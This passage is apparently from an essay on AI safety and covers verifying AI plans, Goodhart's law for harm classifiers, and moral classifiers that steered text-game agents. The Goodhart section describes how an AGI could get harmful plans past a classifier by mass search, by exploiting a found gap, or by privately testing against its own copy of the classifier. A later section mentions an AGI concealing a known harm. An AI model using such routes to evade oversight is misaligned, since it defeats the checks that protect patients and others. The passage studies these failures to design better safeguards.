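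A commenter on Dickson's post noted that a programmer can prove a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, because that is a fact about the program. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database is far harder, because the proof would have to cover everything that could go wrong in every system the program might touch. Proving that a program will never harm people is more like the database problem.

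*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the framework, replies that a specification can be cautious instead of complete. For example, one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any of its proteins might let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a human body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The reply works for infection, but Hatfield-Dodds was talking about whether DNA is safe for humans, and a sequence could code for a poison without infecting anyone.

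The reply also describes a way to avoid specifying harm in full. A capable but untrusted controller runs the system, and the verifier checks only that a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. In the drug case, the verifier would have to show that doctors could stop the treatment at any point and the patient would recover. That is easier to state than "the treatment does no harm", though someone would still need to know that the liver damage develops slowly enough to be reversed.

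The same reply concedes that the approach is less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, and says that formally specifying safety for chatbots "seems intractable". In home care, a verifier might be able to prove that a dispenser never releases more than the maximum dose, but it is much harder to imagine a proof that an AI will never betray a confidence without good reason.

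### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A classifier may be excellent at sorting the plans doctors usually write and still fail when an AGI searches for plans the classifier will pass.

Suppose a classifier wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. If the AGI tries n harmful plans and the classifier's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

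1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 1,000 plans, this comes to 63 percent. The table also shows a classifier that is ten times better:

| Harmful plans tried | Classifier passes 1 in 1,000 | Classifier passes 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

An AGI can cancel a tenfold improvement in the classifier by searching ten times as long. If harmful plans are cheaper or faster, an AGI that optimizes only for cost or speed will keep trying them until the classifier lets one through, even if it doesn't intend any harm.

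Real plans are correlated. A thousand versions of the same drug combination may all pass or all fail, so a blind search is less effective than the table suggests. But an AGI that discovers why one plan passed can use the same gap again with hardly any search.

If the AGI has to submit every plan to an outside classifier, the classifier will usually reject hundreds of plans before a harmful one passes, and the examiners can shut the system down well before that. But if the AGI has its own copy of the classifier, or can predict its outputs, it can privately discard the plans that fail and submit only the one that passes. A developer should therefore withhold at least one classifier from the AGI and count how often it rejects the AGI's plans.

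A calculus that picks the highest total has a similar problem even without a classifier. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the AI's estimates of their totals have random errors with a standard deviation of one unit. The top-scoring plan will look about 3.2 units better than it is, because the AI has picked the plan it overestimated most. The more plans it compares, the more it overrates the winner. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately their students classified fixed examples. They left it to later work to test how accurate such classifiers remain when another system optimises against them.

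### Moral classifiers that steered game players

Text games provide some direct evidence about what happens when a learned classifier guides an agent. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures in which they had labelled the harmful and helpful things a player can do. The agents learned to score points by trial and error. As an "artificial conscience", the researchers used a RoBERTa-large model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS, the sort of classifier that had scored 63.4 percent on the harder test. It judged each possible action, and the agent chose by this formula:

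adjusted value = expected points − penalty, if the classifier calls the action wrong

The agents with a conscience did considerably less harm than agents without one and completed about as much of the games. They did better still when the researchers replaced the classifier's judgements with the correct labels, so the remaining difference was due to the classifier's mistakes rather than to a conflict between morality and winning.

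The conflict was more noticeable in MACHIAVELLI's choose-your-own-adventure games, where Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only to score points tended to behave worse. Telling a language model to act morally, or giving a trained agent a conscience like the one in Jiminy Cricket, reduced the harm but usually lowered the score.

These results show that even a mediocre moral classifier can be useful, but they are weak evidence about Goodhart's law. The players were poor planners by today's standards and chose from short lists of actions. They could not write new actions worded to fool the classifier, as an AGI composing its own plans could. The classifier often fails on harder examples, and its success in the games gives no reason to think it would withstand such attempts.

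### Knowing about a harm and acting on it

Even a perfect classifier doesn't make an AI behave well, because the AI still has to act on the harms it finds. Suppose that in the formula from Jiminy Cricket, the penalty is 10 and a theft is worth 15 points more than any honest action. The agent will steal even though its classifier correctly labels the theft as wrong, and more training data for the classifier would not change this.

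The right response to a detected harm can also be a matter of policy. In *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, Sweeney considers an AGI that assists a person who has chosen a worse option than the one it would recommend. The AGI could refuse to help whenever another option would violate fewer rights. Or it could help as long as the damage stayed below a set threshold, and refuse or even intervene above it. This second policy would leave people some room to make mistakes and learn from them. An AGI could identify the same harms under either policy and yet treat the person very differently.

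An examiner should therefore record the AGI's list and its action separately. If the AGI approves the drug combination and its list omits liver damage, it may have missed the danger or concealed it, and a probe might help tell which. If the list includes liver damage with the right probability and the AGI still approves the combination, the fault lies in how it weighs harms and benefits or in whatever connects its calculation to its behaviour.

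The examiner can test that connection alone by giving the AGI a finished list, with every harm, probability and weight filled in, and checking whether it chooses the option with the best total. A person can work out the correct answer with a calculator, however much more capable the AGI is. The result covers only the AGI's behaviour during the test, so a developer who wants to enforce the same choice in use would need a separate program that does the arithmetic and blocks any option that doesn't have the best total.
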